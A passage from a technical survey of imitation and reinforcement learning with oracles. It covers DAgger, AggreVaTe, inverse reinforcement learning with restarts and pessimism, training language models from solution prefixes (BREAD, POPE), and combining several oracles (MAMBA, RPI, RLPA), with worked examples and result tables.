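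Up to logarithmic factors, about S/H demonstrations and a fixed number of questions are enough to match the oracle's return in a task with S states. Cloning can still lose a constant fraction of the return after a number of demonstrations proportional to S, as can STAGGER after a number of questions proportional to HS.

A simulation with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and 100 steps per episode matched the theory's predictions. Cloning did poorly even when its data covered 80% of the slope. The mixture was much more efficient than either source alone when it began with 800 recorded steps. With only 200 steps, the learner still had to explore the edge first.

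The task is artificial, but the benefit also appeared on the four MuJoCo bodies. When a question used twice as much of the budget as a recorded label, a suitable mixture of the two did better than either alone on the same budget. The suitable share of recorded data varied, and a designer would not know it in advance.

### Oracles that return values

DAgger counts every disagreement with the oracle as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that a learner can therefore achieve a low rate of disagreement by driving a car off a cliff at once. This can happen if the oracle always answers "straight ahead" once the car has gone over, because that answer is very easy to imitate.

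Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), trains on the consequences of actions. In each episode the learner acts up to a randomly chosen step and tries some action there, then the oracle finishes the episode. The total reward from that step onwards estimates the action's Q. These estimates go into a growing pool, as in DAgger, but the learner now trains to choose actions with high values.

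The extra information in the oracle's values matters most when the learner can't avoid all mistakes. Suppose a small network must make an error at one of two places: a junction it meets in 10% of episodes, where an error loses 1 point, or a bend by a cliff it meets in 5% of episodes, where an error loses 90. If the network is trained to minimise disagreements with the oracle, it will tend to fail at the bend, which is rarer, and lose an average of 4.5 points per episode. If it is trained to minimise lost value, it will tend to fail at the junction and lose an average of 0.1.

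AggreVaTe's guarantee therefore has no separate factor for recoverability. Its regret is at most H times the average value that the best available policy loses on the pooled states, plus terms that shrink with more rounds. However, the oracle has to finish a whole episode to evaluate a single action. When the learner tries actions at random, the bound also grows with the square root of the number of actions.

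An oracle's values can mislead a learner that is much less skilled. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a short road to the goal runs between two cliffs and a long road is safe. The oracle can drive the short road, so its values favour that road. A less skilled learner that follows these values takes the short road and eventually falls, even though it could have driven the long one safely. A learner trained on DAgger's labels would also take the short road, because the oracle that provides the labels does.

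Daswani and colleagues built RLAdvice on DAgger. RLAdvice gives the learner limited access to an oracle that returns the value of an action under the best possible policy. A person could hardly provide such values, because judging that one steering angle is worth 7.2 points and another 6.9 means forecasting the whole remaining episode twice. In his lecture slides *Learning by Cheating*, Bagnell lists three difficulties with human oracles in robotics: getting them to do the task well, to produce enough data and to provide values. He proposes making a computer the teacher.

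*Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* reports that planning programs scored far higher on Atari games than the best learned players of the time, but they used information that human players lack and ran orders of magnitude too slowly for real play. Despite these drawbacks, a planner can serve as an oracle by labelling training data for a fast network, which then plays the game.

A learner can also gain some of the advantage of values from an oracle that supplies only actions. OVI, a method from *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, starts with a set of candidate value functions that includes the oracle's. It works through the episode one step at a time and queries the oracle for its action in states that the learner reaches. It then finds the candidate that puts the value of the oracle's actions furthest above that of the learner's, and shifts the learner towards actions that have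 high values under that candidate. It repeats this until no candidate shows a large gap. Since the oracle's value function is among the candidates, the learner's return must then be close to the oracle's.

Learning the oracle's values instead of copying its actions helps when its policy is more complicated than its values. An oracle may choose between equally good actions by some complicated rule, which a cloning or DAgger learner has to reproduce but a value function doesn't need to represent. In four simple control tasks, the oracle was a network with 64 units per layer and the learners had between 2 and 64. Cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units per layer but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI still performed well with 2.

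This result depends on being able to ask the oracle questions. The same paper constructs tasks with only two candidate value functions in which any method that uses only recorded demonstrations needs a number of them proportional to the number of states. OVI's guarantee is still loose, since it allows the number of questions to grow with the fifth power of H.

### Where asking breaks down

All these methods assume that the oracle's answers are as good in the states the learner reaches as in those the oracle reaches itself. Park and colleagues warn that their oracle, which follows a planned movement, may give abrupt or unreliable corrections when it starts in the middle of a learner's failure. They discard failed recoveries, which keeps bad labels out of the training data but leaves the learner without help in the states that are hardest to recover from.

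People have trouble with unfamiliar states too. Li and Zhang mention earlier findings that people give inconsistent labels when they add them after the event. Many robotics systems therefore use live takeovers instead. *TILDE* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system adds the person's recovery actions to its training data. A takeover lets the person feel the controls, but it produces labels only where the person noticed a problem.

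Takeovers can also reduce the human's effort. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) reports that correcting a partly trained robot is easier than steering it through the whole task, because its movements are already roughly right. On three real tasks in *RoboPrompt* (2026), successive DAgger rounds raised the success rate while the amount of human steering fell or stayed about the same.

These methods still need someone to watch the learner. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) argues that relying on human corrections makes them expensive to extend to new tasks and environments, and uses coding agents to build a correcting program for each failure it observes.

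More human help may also fail to make a policy fully reliable. In *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026), training with human takeovers raised success rates on six robot tasks from 0–33% to 60–100%. Policies that learned from specialists trained by reinforcement learning reached 100% on all six. The takeovers also added data, so the improvement over the starting policy cannot be attributed to asking alone.

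In his slides, Bagnell suggests reserving an interactive oracle for the hard case, in which the learner cannot represent the oracle's policy and the demonstrations miss states the learner will reach. If the learner can represent the policy, he advises collecting plenty of data and cloning the oracle.

Finally, DAgger has to let a partly trained policy act, and the most informative states are often dangerous. If the policy makes an irreversible mistake, labelling the state that follows can't undo the damage. In Super Tux Kart, the game put a fallen kart back on the track, but a real vehicle needs someone ready to take over or a way to collect corrections without driving. *SteerUMI* (2026) collects corrections for manipulation without moving a robot, by having people carry them out with handheld devices.

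## Using demonstrations to shorten the search for reward

Behaviour cloning and DAgger both train the learner to copy the oracle's actions. A learner that can practise in the environment can also use demonstrations to find where the reward is. The demonstrations may then need to include only the states the oracle passed through, not its actions.

### The combination lock

Theorists often illustrate the search for reward with a combination lock. Suppose the lock requires 20 presses, each a choice between two buttons, and gives one point at the end if every press was right. There are 2^20 possible sequences, just over a million. A failed attempt scores zero whether it went wrong at the first press or the last, so the learner can't tell which press to change. A learner that never repeated a sequence would need about half a million attempts on average.

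Now suppose that a demonstration shows the 20 states in which the oracle pressed a button, but not which buttons it pressed, and that a simulator can start an episode in any of these states. The learner starts in the last of these states, where one of the two buttons opens the lock, so two attempts are enough. It then starts one state earlier, tries each button there and finishes with the press it has just learned. Working back to the first state this way takes at most 40 attempts and 420 presses.

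The learner could also work forwards here by keeping whichever button led to the next state in the demonstration. But working backwards relies only on the reward, so it still works if the learner cannot get from one of the oracle's states to the next in a single move.

Restarts can help even without a demonstration. In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) construct an environment from 2^(2H) locks, where H is the horizon, and each episode takes place in one lock chosen at random. Without restarts, the learner almost never sees the same lock twice, so it can't compare two buttons in the same place. For one set of candidate policies, it needs a number of episodes exponential in H. With a simulator that can return to earlier states, the exponent grows only with the square root of H, apart from a logarithmic factor.

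### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

The learner in the lock example receives a reward, but in many tasks nobody can specify a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers one from demonstrations and trains the learner to maximize it. Since many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, the learner has to do well under all the plausible ones.

For example, suppose an oracle driver brakes hard 0.2 times per trip on average, while the learner does so 0.5 times and drives identically otherwise. The learner's regret is 0.9 if the penalty for a hard stop is 3 points, and zero if there is no penalty. The penalty is hidden from the learner, but if the learner reduces its average to 0.2, its regret is zero whatever the penalty is.

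Averages like these are called moments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, describe imitation as a game in which the learner tries to match the oracle's moments and an opponent looks for the largest mismatch. The learner chooses its policy π to minimise

max [J(oracle, f) − J(π, f)]

where J(π, f) is the expected return of π under the reward function f, and the maximum is over all candidate reward functions. If the true reward function is among the candidates, the learner's regret cannot be larger than this maximum.

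The same game can compare action values instead of rewards, and Swamy and colleagues use this to show what different kinds of access can guarantee. In the table, ε is the average per-step mismatch remaining after training, and μ is recoverability. The bounds omit constants.

| What the learner can use | What it compares with the oracle | Bound on regret | With H = 100 and ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
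| Recorded demonstrations | Action values in the oracle's states | εH² | 10 |
| Demonstrations and practice | Rewards over whole episodes | εH | 0.1 |
| Practice and live questions, as in DAgger | Action values in the learner's states | εμH | 0.1 if μ = 1, 10 if μ = 100 |

Practice therefore gives a bound that grows only linearly in H, without oracle queries or any assumption about recoverability. For the first two kinds of access, Swamy and colleagues also give examples in which the regret matches the bound up to a constant.

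However, ε measures something different in each row. Suppose a driver goes over a cliff at the first step in one trip out of a thousand, and otherwise drives perfectly for 100 steps. In the oracle's states, this driver errs only at the first step, so the average error per step is 0.00001. A comparison of whole trips also counts the steps spent at the bottom of the cliff, which raises ε to about 0.001. Both bounds then come to about 0.1 points, which is what the driver loses. With practice, the measured error already includes the consequences of each mistake, so a small error guarantees a small regret. But that error is harder to reduce, because the learner has to match where the oracle goes as well as what it does there.

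### Why the search can still be exponential

Inverse reinforcement learning usually alternates between two loops. The outer loop chooses a reward function under which the oracle does much better than the learner. The inner loop trains the learner on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, so the learner may face the whole search problem again.

In the lock, the outer loop might give one point for the oracle's final state and one for some other final state. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a tree with this kind of reward. A learner starting from scratch may have to try a large share of the million sequences to reach either rewarded state, although the demonstrations already show how to reach one of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that,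 with A actions per step, standard methods can need a number of interactions that grows as A^H just to bring regret below half of the best possible return.

Their remedy is to start practice in states from the demonstrations. Their algorithm MMDP (Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming) trains a separate policy for each step, starting from the last step. It places the learner in a state the oracle visited at that step, tries a random action, and lets the policies already trained for later steps finish the episode. It uses many such trials to select the policy for that step that comes closest to the oracle under the least favourable reward function.

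For a fixed accuracy at each step, the total number of interactions grows as H⁴, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Doubling the horizon from 20 to 40 therefore multiplies the number of interactions by 16 and the number of button sequences by about a million.

MMDP can also compensate for the learner's weaknesses, which cloning cannot. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a track of three rows, where the learner earns a point for each step it spends in the top two. The oracle always stays in the middle row. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step wrongly moves down 10% of the time, and its later policies go straight ahead. Cloning would copy the oracle and stay in the middle row at the first step, and over 100 steps the learner would lose about 10 points on average. The trials in MMDP show that moving up first is better, because a slip at the second step then leaves the learner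 in the middle row, where it still earns points.

But MMDP trains only in states that the oracle visited, so one early mistake can take the learner to a state it has never trained in. MMDP's worst-case regret grows with H², as it does for recorded demonstrations, and Swamy and colleagues prove that this bound is tight. They therefore propose FILTER, which mixes restarts from the oracle's states, to shorten the search, with ordinary starts, to expose the learner to its own mistakes. On simulated continuous control tasks, FILTER was more efficient than standard inverse reinforcement learning.

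### Pessimism instead of restarts

Restarts are often impossible on a physical robot, so Wu and colleagues looked for other ways to shorten the inner search. One simple method is to label the demonstrations with the current reward function and add them to the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the learner trains. They tested this on four simulated bodies, in training iterations of 5,000 steps. On one body, adding the demonstrations cut the number of iterations needed to reach 90% of the oracle's return from 331 to 299. On the other three, the learner with demonstrations reached that level in 140 to 207 iterations, while the learner without them had not reached it when the runs ended after 200 to 438 iterations.

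Adding demonstrations to the buffer doesn't remove the exponential worst case. If the oracle always goes left, the buffer contains evidence that left is good but none that right is bad, so the learner may still explore every route to the right. Wu and colleagues solve this with pessimism, which assigns low values to actions missing from the data, so the learner has no reason to explore them.

They obtain this behaviour by using offline reinforcement learning in the inner loop. Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset, so they have to avoid actions whose results they cannot check. Here the learner also adds its own episodes to the dataset after each round, which lets it learn to recover from small mistakes. The combined method matched the oracle with much less practice than earlier methods. Offline algorithms that did better on their own also tended to do better inside it.

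A pessimistic learner is unlikely to discover a better route than the oracle's. This matters little when the true reward is unknown, since the learner could not recognise the route as better, but it matters more when the learner observes the reward.

### Demonstrations alongside a known reward

A learner that sees rewards can surpass the oracle if it stops copying when copying no longer helps. Nair, McGrew and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack up to six blocks in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), using 100 demonstrations a person recorded in virtual reality. The demonstrations were imperfect, and the person sometimes dropped a block.

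The learner had two networks, a policy that chose the arm's movements and a critic that estimated their action values, Q. It also used hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever it did achieve. Nair and colleagues put the demonstrations in a second replay buffer and added a cloning loss to the usual training of the policy:

loss = Σ ‖π(s) − a‖², over demonstrated pairs (s, a) for which Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s))

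Here a is the oracle's action in state s, and π(s) is the learner's. The condition on the right is called the Q-filter. If the critic estimates a value of 6 for the oracle's action and 4 for the learner's, the loss pulls the learner's action towards the oracle's. Once the critic's estimate for the learner's action rises to 7, the pair (s, a) drops out of the loss. The oracle's influence therefore fades separately for each action, but this is only as reliable as the critic's estimates.

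In another version, some episodes started from states chosen at random from the demonstrations. The table gives the success rate of the best policy from each training run, or the median of these rates where there was more than one run. "Practice alone" means hindsight experience replay without demonstrations.

| Blocks in the stack | Reward | Cloning alone | Practice alone | Practice with cloning loss and Q-filter | The same with restarts |
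|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Only for the full stack | 65% | 0% | 99% | 97% |
| 3 | Only for the full stack | 1% | 0% | 99% | 89% |
| 4 | Only for the full stack | Not reported | Not reported | 1% | 54% |
| 4 | For each block | 0% | 0% | 91% | 73% |
| 5 | For each block | Not reported | Not reported | 49% | 50% |
| 6 | For each block | Not reported | Not reported | 4% | 32% |

Restarts helped most on tasks where the search for reward was hardest, but they lowered success on the easier tasks. Nair and colleagues suggest that restarts give late states too much weight and make the critic's estimates unrealistically high. The evidence for the taller stacks is limited to two training runs each for four and five blocks and one for six.

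The cloning loss mattered more than the restarts. Without it, a learner rewarded for each block it stacked added one more block and then stopped, because continuing risked knocking over the blocks already in place. The Q-filter sped up learning on three blocks but had mixed results on taller stacks.

Cloning the demonstrations and then practising worked no better than cloning alone. Cloning had trained the policy but not the critic, whose first, nearly random estimates quickly destroyed what the policy had learned.

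### Restarts that a program generates

Demonstrations are only one source of useful starting states. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) generated them with a program called OmniReset, which uses no demonstrations. The user specifies the object to move, its goal positions and the area in which the robot works. The program then creates four kinds of starting state in a physics simulator:

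- the gripper somewhere in the work area, with the object on the table
- the gripper next to the object
- the object in the air, held in a stable grasp
- the object at or near its goal, for example a peg partly inserted in its hole

Training picked starting states at random from all four groups. Even so, the learner first succeeded from states near the goal and then from states further and further away, much like the learner that solves the lock backwards. The reward was the same for every task and included small bonuses for bringing the gripper to the object and the object to its goal.

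Yin and colleagues compared OmniReset with three methods that each used 100 successful demonstrations. One added a cloning loss, and the other two restarted episodes from states in the demonstrations. All three did much worse than OmniReset when the object could start anywhere in a wide area. They could often finish a task from near the goal but rarely complete it from the beginning. They also failed more often after small pushes, while OmniReset's policies coped with large ones. This suggests that restarting from states in 100 demonstrations gives a policy too narrow a range of experience for tasks that can begin in many different ways.

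In simulation, OmniReset's policies succeeded in 95% of attempts at inserting a peg, 94% at screwing in a table leg and 90% at inserting a drawer. These policies used the exact positions of objects, so the researchers used 80,000 simulated episodes to train camera-based policies to imitate them. On a real robot, the camera-based policies succeeded in 85%, 56% and 15% of attempts at the same three tasks. Policies cloned from 100 real demonstrations succeeded in about 2% of attempts, but they had far less data, so the difference is not due to restarts alone.

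The approach needs a simulator, rigid objects and a program that finds good grasps, and it worked well only with many simulations running in parallel. For tasks that don't meet these conditions, demonstrations may still be the easiest way to find useful starting states.

### When neither practice nor the oracle's values are enough

Jia and colleagues studied whether a learner can do without demonstrations and restarts if an oracle gives it Q, which measures how good an action is when the oracle's own policy is followed afterwards. They show that the learner needs both these values and practice in the environment. A learner that only practises faces the exponential search again. If it has only the values, it doesn't know which states its actions lead to, so it may have to query the oracle about every action in every state.

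If the oracle's policy is among the learner's candidates, the combination is enough. The method AggreVaTe, which trains on the consequences of actions, then needs a number of episodes and questions of order

A²H²·log(|Π|/δ)/ε²

to bring regret below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and the return is at most 1. Suppose there are two actions, one candidate for each sequence, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For 20 steps, and ignoring constants, this comes to about 2.7 million, which is more than the number of sequences in the lock. For 60 steps it is about 64 million, compared with more than 10^18 sequences.

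Without realizability, even the combination can fail, as in Li's environments where the number of questions grows with the number of candidate policies. An example from Jia and colleagues shows why. The learner moves through a tree of forks, and the right choice at one hidden fork near the end earns a point. Every other route leads to a room chosen at random from an enormous number of rooms. Each room has two buttons, one of which gives a point, and there is no pattern to which one it is.

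The oracle can press the right button in every room, so it can earn its point by any route, and its value for every early choice is 1. These values are correct for the oracle but don't help a learner that cannot memorise all the buttons. That learner has to find the hidden fork, and the oracle's values reveal it only if the learner queries that exact place. The learner still has to search for the fork even if the simulator can restart in any state.

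Jia and colleagues contrast this with a positive result that Amortila and colleagues published in 2022. It assumes that the value of a situation has a simple form, a weighted sum of d known features. A learner that can restart anywhere can then find a nearly optimal policy with a number of restarts and questions that grows only polynomially with d. The oracle only has to recommend actions.

### Starting a language model partway through a solution

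Restarts are easy with text, because a language model can be given the opening of a known solution and left to complete the remaining steps. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently, it solves a T-step problem with probability p^T from the start and p^τ when only τ steps remain. With p = 1/2, it would solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts from the start, and about once in eight with three steps left.

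*BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to train small models on solutions by larger ones. The small model first makes eight attempts at a problem without help. If they all fail, the program divides the larger model's solution into ten parts and searches for a useful prefix, starting with the first half. It gives a longer prefix if all the new attempts fail and a shorter one if they all succeed. It stops when some succeed and others fail, because the small model can then learn from the difference. As the small model improves, it needs shorter prefixes and eventually none.

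The prefix can help even when the model could not have written the solution. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a line of numbered states, where the oracle jumps several states at a time and the learner can move only one. Cloning fails because the learner can't make the jumps. Practice from the start takes too long because a learner that steps left or right at random needs about K² steps to reach state K. The learner can instead start from the oracle's last stop before the goal, then from the stop before that, and so on, joining the short routes it finds. If K is 100 and the oracle makes 20 jumps, episodes of about 500 steps are enough, ignoring constants, compared with about 10,000 for a random walk from the start.

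BREAD clearly outperformed the alternatives on one of the two collections of mathematics problems tested. On NuminaMath-CoT, a model with three billion parameters scored 64.7% with BREAD, compared with 47.5% with reinforcement learning alone and 53.7% with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. On the easier MATH collection, BREAD scored 84.3% and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning scored 84.6%. BREAD used the larger model's solutions for only about 37% of the training problems in NuminaMath-CoT and 19% in MATH.

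Zhang and colleagues also selected 500 problems that the fine-tuned small model had failed three times, and kept a fifth for testing. Training on the rest steadily raised BREAD's test scores but barely improved those of the other methods. However, three failures are weak evidence that the model cannot solve a problem.

Qu and colleagues used a stricter test, selecting problems that a four-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in all 128 attempts. Their method, POPE, cuts the solution at several evenly spaced points and uses the shortest prefix from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, it uses a random prefix of less than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts include the prefix, and the rest contain only the problem. POPE never trains the model to reproduce the prefix, whereas self-distillation would train it to match a copy of itself that had seen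 the solution.

Unlike BREAD, POPE keeps the same prefix throughout training, so the model's starting point never moves back to the beginning as it does for the learner in the lock. The model has to learn to start from the beginning by training on the prompts without a prefix. The table gives success rates without a prefix. The hard problems were used in training, while AIME and HMMT are separate mathematics competitions.

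| Training problems | Prefixes in training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, best of 16 | AIME 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| 256 hard | No | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| 256 hard | Yes | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | No | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
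| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | Yes | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

The model keeps the skill without the prefix, but the size of the benefit depends on the other training problems. When the model trained only on hard problems, it eventually solved some of them by luck with ordinary reinforcement learning and learned from those successes, so prefixes raised the success rate on a single attempt by only two percentage points. When the training set also included easy problems, prefixes raised it by nearly twelve. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards and holds back progress on the rest. Prefixes reduce this effect by letting the model earn rewards on hard problems early in training.

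Supervised fine-tuning on the full text of the same human-written solutions did much worse. The model solved 2.0% of the hard problems in single attempts, and its AIME score fell to 33.9%, well below where it started. Qu and colleagues suggest that people write solutions in a style very different from the model's own reasoning, and that copying this style disrupts what the model could already do.

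They also tested why the skill carries over. Models that reason at length often go back over earlier steps, so an attempt that starts from a prefix can return to points the model could have reached unaided. When instructed not to repeat or refer to anything in the prefix, the model solved more problems with the prefix and fewer without it. The model therefore seems to learn more from a prefix when it works through the contents again than when it only continues from the end.

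Both studies used models with at most four billion parameters, so they do not show how much prefixes would help larger ones. A prefix also cannot help a model that doesn't understand it. Zhang and colleagues note that a small model may fail even when given the full solution, and suggest prompting the larger model to write simpler solutions.

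## Learning from oracles that are flawed or disagree

A learner that copies an oracle perfectly earns the same reward as the oracle. Copying a flawed oracle therefore can't produce better performance than the oracle's own, however many demonstrations it provides. To do better, a learner usually needs to learn from rewards as well as from the oracle.

One exception arises when the demonstrations come from many people who make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They prove that low-temperature sampling, which makes a model favour its most likely moves, can produce this improvement. Suppose three players each blunder in a different third of positions and otherwise play the same good move. A model that copies the mixture faithfully blunders a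 third of the time, but one that always plays the most common move never blunders, because two of the three players are right in every position. If all three made the same mistakes, choosing the most common move would not help.

### Improving on one oracle

A learner that knows the oracle's action values can do better than copy it. One-step policy improvement takes the action with the highest Q under the oracle's policy in each state. The learner's expected return is the oracle's plus the sum of the advantages of the actions the learner takes, averaged over its own episodes. The best action's advantage is never negative, so the improved policy is at least as good as the oracle from every state.

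The half-trained delivery robot is an example of a flawed oracle. It earns 7 on average. One round of improvement produces a policy that takes the bridge, which has the higher Q, and earns 8. The best policy without a radio takes the path and earns 9, but the first round does not find it because the path's Q reflects the oracle's failures at the gate. A second round would start from the improved policy, which always pushes, and would choose the path.

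AggreVaTe aims at one round of improvement, so it can beat a flawed oracle but may stop short of the best policy.

### Combining two drivers

Different oracles may be good at different parts of a task. Suppose a route has a town leg followed by a hill leg, and a car earns 1 point for each leg it completes on time. A car that is late on the first leg still continues to the second. If the oracles are a town driver who is on time only in town and a hill driver who is on time only in the hills, each earns 1 point per trip.

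A simple way to combine the oracles is max-following, in which the learner follows whichever oracle has the higher value in the current state. At the start of the route, both drivers have a value of 1, so they tie. If the learner follows the hill driver, it is late in town and earns only 1 point in total. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (2024) points out that the return from max-following can depend on how the learner breaks ties.

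Cheng and colleagues instead apply policy improvement to the highest of the oracles' values:

f_max(s) = max over oracles k of V_k(s)

The learner chooses the action that maximizes immediate reward plus the expected f_max in the next state. On the route, f_max is 1 at the start of the hill leg, because the hill driver can earn a point from there. Driving well in town therefore has a value of 1 + 1 = 2, and driving badly 0 + 1 = 1. The learner drives well in town and then in the hills.

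| Strategy | Town leg | Hill leg | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the town driver | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy the hill driver | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pick a driver at random on each leg | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average | 1 on average |
| Max-following, if the tie goes to the hill driver | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-following, if the tie goes to the town driver | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Look one step ahead with f_max | 1 | 1 | 2 |

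Cheng and colleagues prove that max-following and looking ahead both do at least as well as the best oracle from every state, but neither is always better than the other. Suppose the car could skip the route and do another job for 1.5 points, which neither driver ever takes. The lookahead learner would take the job because f_max at the start of the route is only 1, the most either driver would earn by completing the whole route alone. The learner could earn 2 on the route by combining the drivers' skills. A max-following learner would drive the route, and would earn 2 if the tie between the drivers went to the town driver.

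When one oracle is better than the others in every state, looking ahead can improve on it, whereas max-following just copies it.

### MAMBA

In practice, the learner knows neither the oracles' values nor the effects of its actions. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, MAMBA (Max-aggregation of Multiple Baselines), estimates what it needs by repeating four steps:

1. The learner acts up to a randomly chosen step, then a randomly chosen oracle finishes the episode.
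2. The rewards that the oracle collects help to train a network that estimates its values.
3. The learner completes an episode alone, and MAMBA scores each action as the reward plus f_max in the next state minus f_max in the current state.
4. An update to the policy makes actions with high scores more likely.

After N rounds, the best policy found so far has an expected return of at least

f_max(start) + Δ − ε − O(β + √(ν/N))

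Here Δ is how much looking ahead improves on f_max, and ε is the part of that improvement that the learner's policy class cannot achieve. The last term comes from errors in the updates, which have bias β and variance ν. On the two-leg route, f_max(start) and Δ are both 1, so the bound approaches 2 if the learner can represent the lookahead policy and has accurate value estimates. More rounds average out the variance but not the bias, so persistent errors in the value estimates can limit what the learner achieves.

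MAMBA can also look further ahead. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the scores of later actions count towards the score of an earlier one. At λ = 0 the learner looks one step ahead, as in AggreVaTe, and at λ = 1 the oracles' values cancel out, leaving ordinary reinforcement learning. A higher λ allows larger improvements on the oracles but makes the updates noisier.

In 2020, Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on four simulated control tasks, with partly trained networks as oracles. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the oracles scored between 9 and 87. A version of AggreVaTe for neural networks learned from the best oracle and far outperformed that oracle, but did not reach the best possible score. MAMBA with λ = 0.9 scored higher using the same oracle, while λ = 0.5 gave the worst results. On all four tasks, MAMBA with λ = 0.9 did much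 better than both AggreVaTe and reinforcement learning without an oracle.

Adding oracles weaker than the best one often sped up learning, although the benefit was smaller on the more complex tasks. Having several oracles also protected against a poor choice of oracle. MAMBA learned more slowly than reinforcement learning alone when it used one oracle picked at random from the weak CartPole set, but it did significantly better with several. When the best oracles were fairly good, adding too many others reduced performance because the learner had to use more of its episodes to estimate their values.

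### Adding the learner to the set

MAMBA keeps comparing the learner with the original oracles, even after the learner outperforms them. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with RPI (Robust Policy Improvement), which adds the learner's current policy to the set of oracles, so that the maximum includes the learner's own value. The learner still improves on an oracle where that oracle has the highest value, and otherwise improves on itself by ordinary reinforcement learning.

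This makes further rounds of improvement possible, such as the second round that leads the delivery robot to take the path.

RPI also changes which oracle finishes each episode. MAMBA picks one at random, which wastes episodes on poor oracles. MAPS, a method from *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, picks the most promising one and provably needs fewer samples. RPI extends this choice to include the learner. It trains five networks to estimate each policy's value and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. It adds the uncertainty to each oracle's estimate and subtracts it from the learner's, so the learner finishes the episode itself only when it is clearly better than the oracles.

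For example, suppose an oracle's estimated value is 7 with an uncertainty of 2, and the learner's is 6 with an uncertainty of 0.5. RPI compares 9 (7 + 2) with 5.5 (6 − 0.5) and lets the oracle finish the episode, which provides more data about the oracle. But when RPI updates the policy, it does not use the highest estimate if that estimate's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which was 0.5 in the experiments. It therefore uses the learner's value of 6 until it has a more reliable estimate for the oracle.

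Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on RPI's return that is no worse than MAMBA's. In their 2023 experiments, RPI outperformed five other methods, including MAMBA and MAPS, on all eight simulated control tasks. Each task had three oracles, saved at different stages of training. In most tasks with frequent rewards, reinforcement learning alone eventually overtook the imitation methods. In tasks with rare rewards, the imitation methods learned faster but soon stopped improving. RPI started by following the oracles and relied more on its own values as it improved.

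On Cartpole, RPI scored 645 with three oracles and under 600 with any one of them. Across all the tasks, accounting for uncertainty when choosing which policy finished the episode improved results by 40%. The oracles in these experiments were networks that could take over in any simulated state, which a human oracle may be unable or unwilling to do.

### Choosing one policy from a set

A learner with several ready-made policies could also find the best one and use only that. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2013) analyses this approach in a task that runs continuously instead of in episodes. Its algorithm, RLPA, records each policy's average reward and adds a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as the policy runs longer. RLPA runs the policy with the highest total until that policy's number of steps has doubled, then compares them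 all again. If a policy's rewards fall too far below its earlier average, RLPA sets it aside for a while.

With m policies and T steps, the total regret relative to the best policy in the set is at most of order √(mT), ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Running four times as long doubles this bound but halves the regret it allows per step. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, because RLPA estimates only one average per policy and never models the environment. But its constants are so large that, with four policies, rewards between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, it exceeds the greatest possible loss until about 50 million steps.

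RLPA did much better in practice than this bound guarantees. Azar and colleagues tested it in grid worlds for 100,000 steps, giving it four policies that included the optimal one. As the grid grew, RLPA's regret per step stayed about the same, while the regret of UCRL2, a standard algorithm that learns about every state, rose sharply.

The guarantee assumes that the best policy earns the same long-run average reward from any starting state. This rules out traps, which could make it dangerous to try the other policies. If one of those policies drives the delivery robot into the river and it cannot get out, switching to the best policy afterwards cannot make up for the loss.

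RLPA also isn't guaranteed to find a policy better than those it receives. If the best of them earns 0.8 per step and the optimum is 0.9, the learner falls at least 10,000 points short of the optimum over 100,000 steps, and the gap grows in proportion to time. A general algorithm such as UCRL2 would eventually overtake it. RLPA can't combine the drivers' skills on the two-leg route either, because it evaluates each driver as a whole and both average 1 point per trip.

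### Taking advice only when uncertain

A learner can also decide action by action whether to follow an oracle. In *Some Supervision Required*, the method CCGE (Critic Confidence Guided Exploration) compares the oracle's suggested action with the learner's own. For each action, it adds an uncertainty estimate to the learner's estimate of Q. The learner follows the suggestion if

(optimistic value of the suggestion − optimistic value of its own action) / Q of its own action ≥ λ

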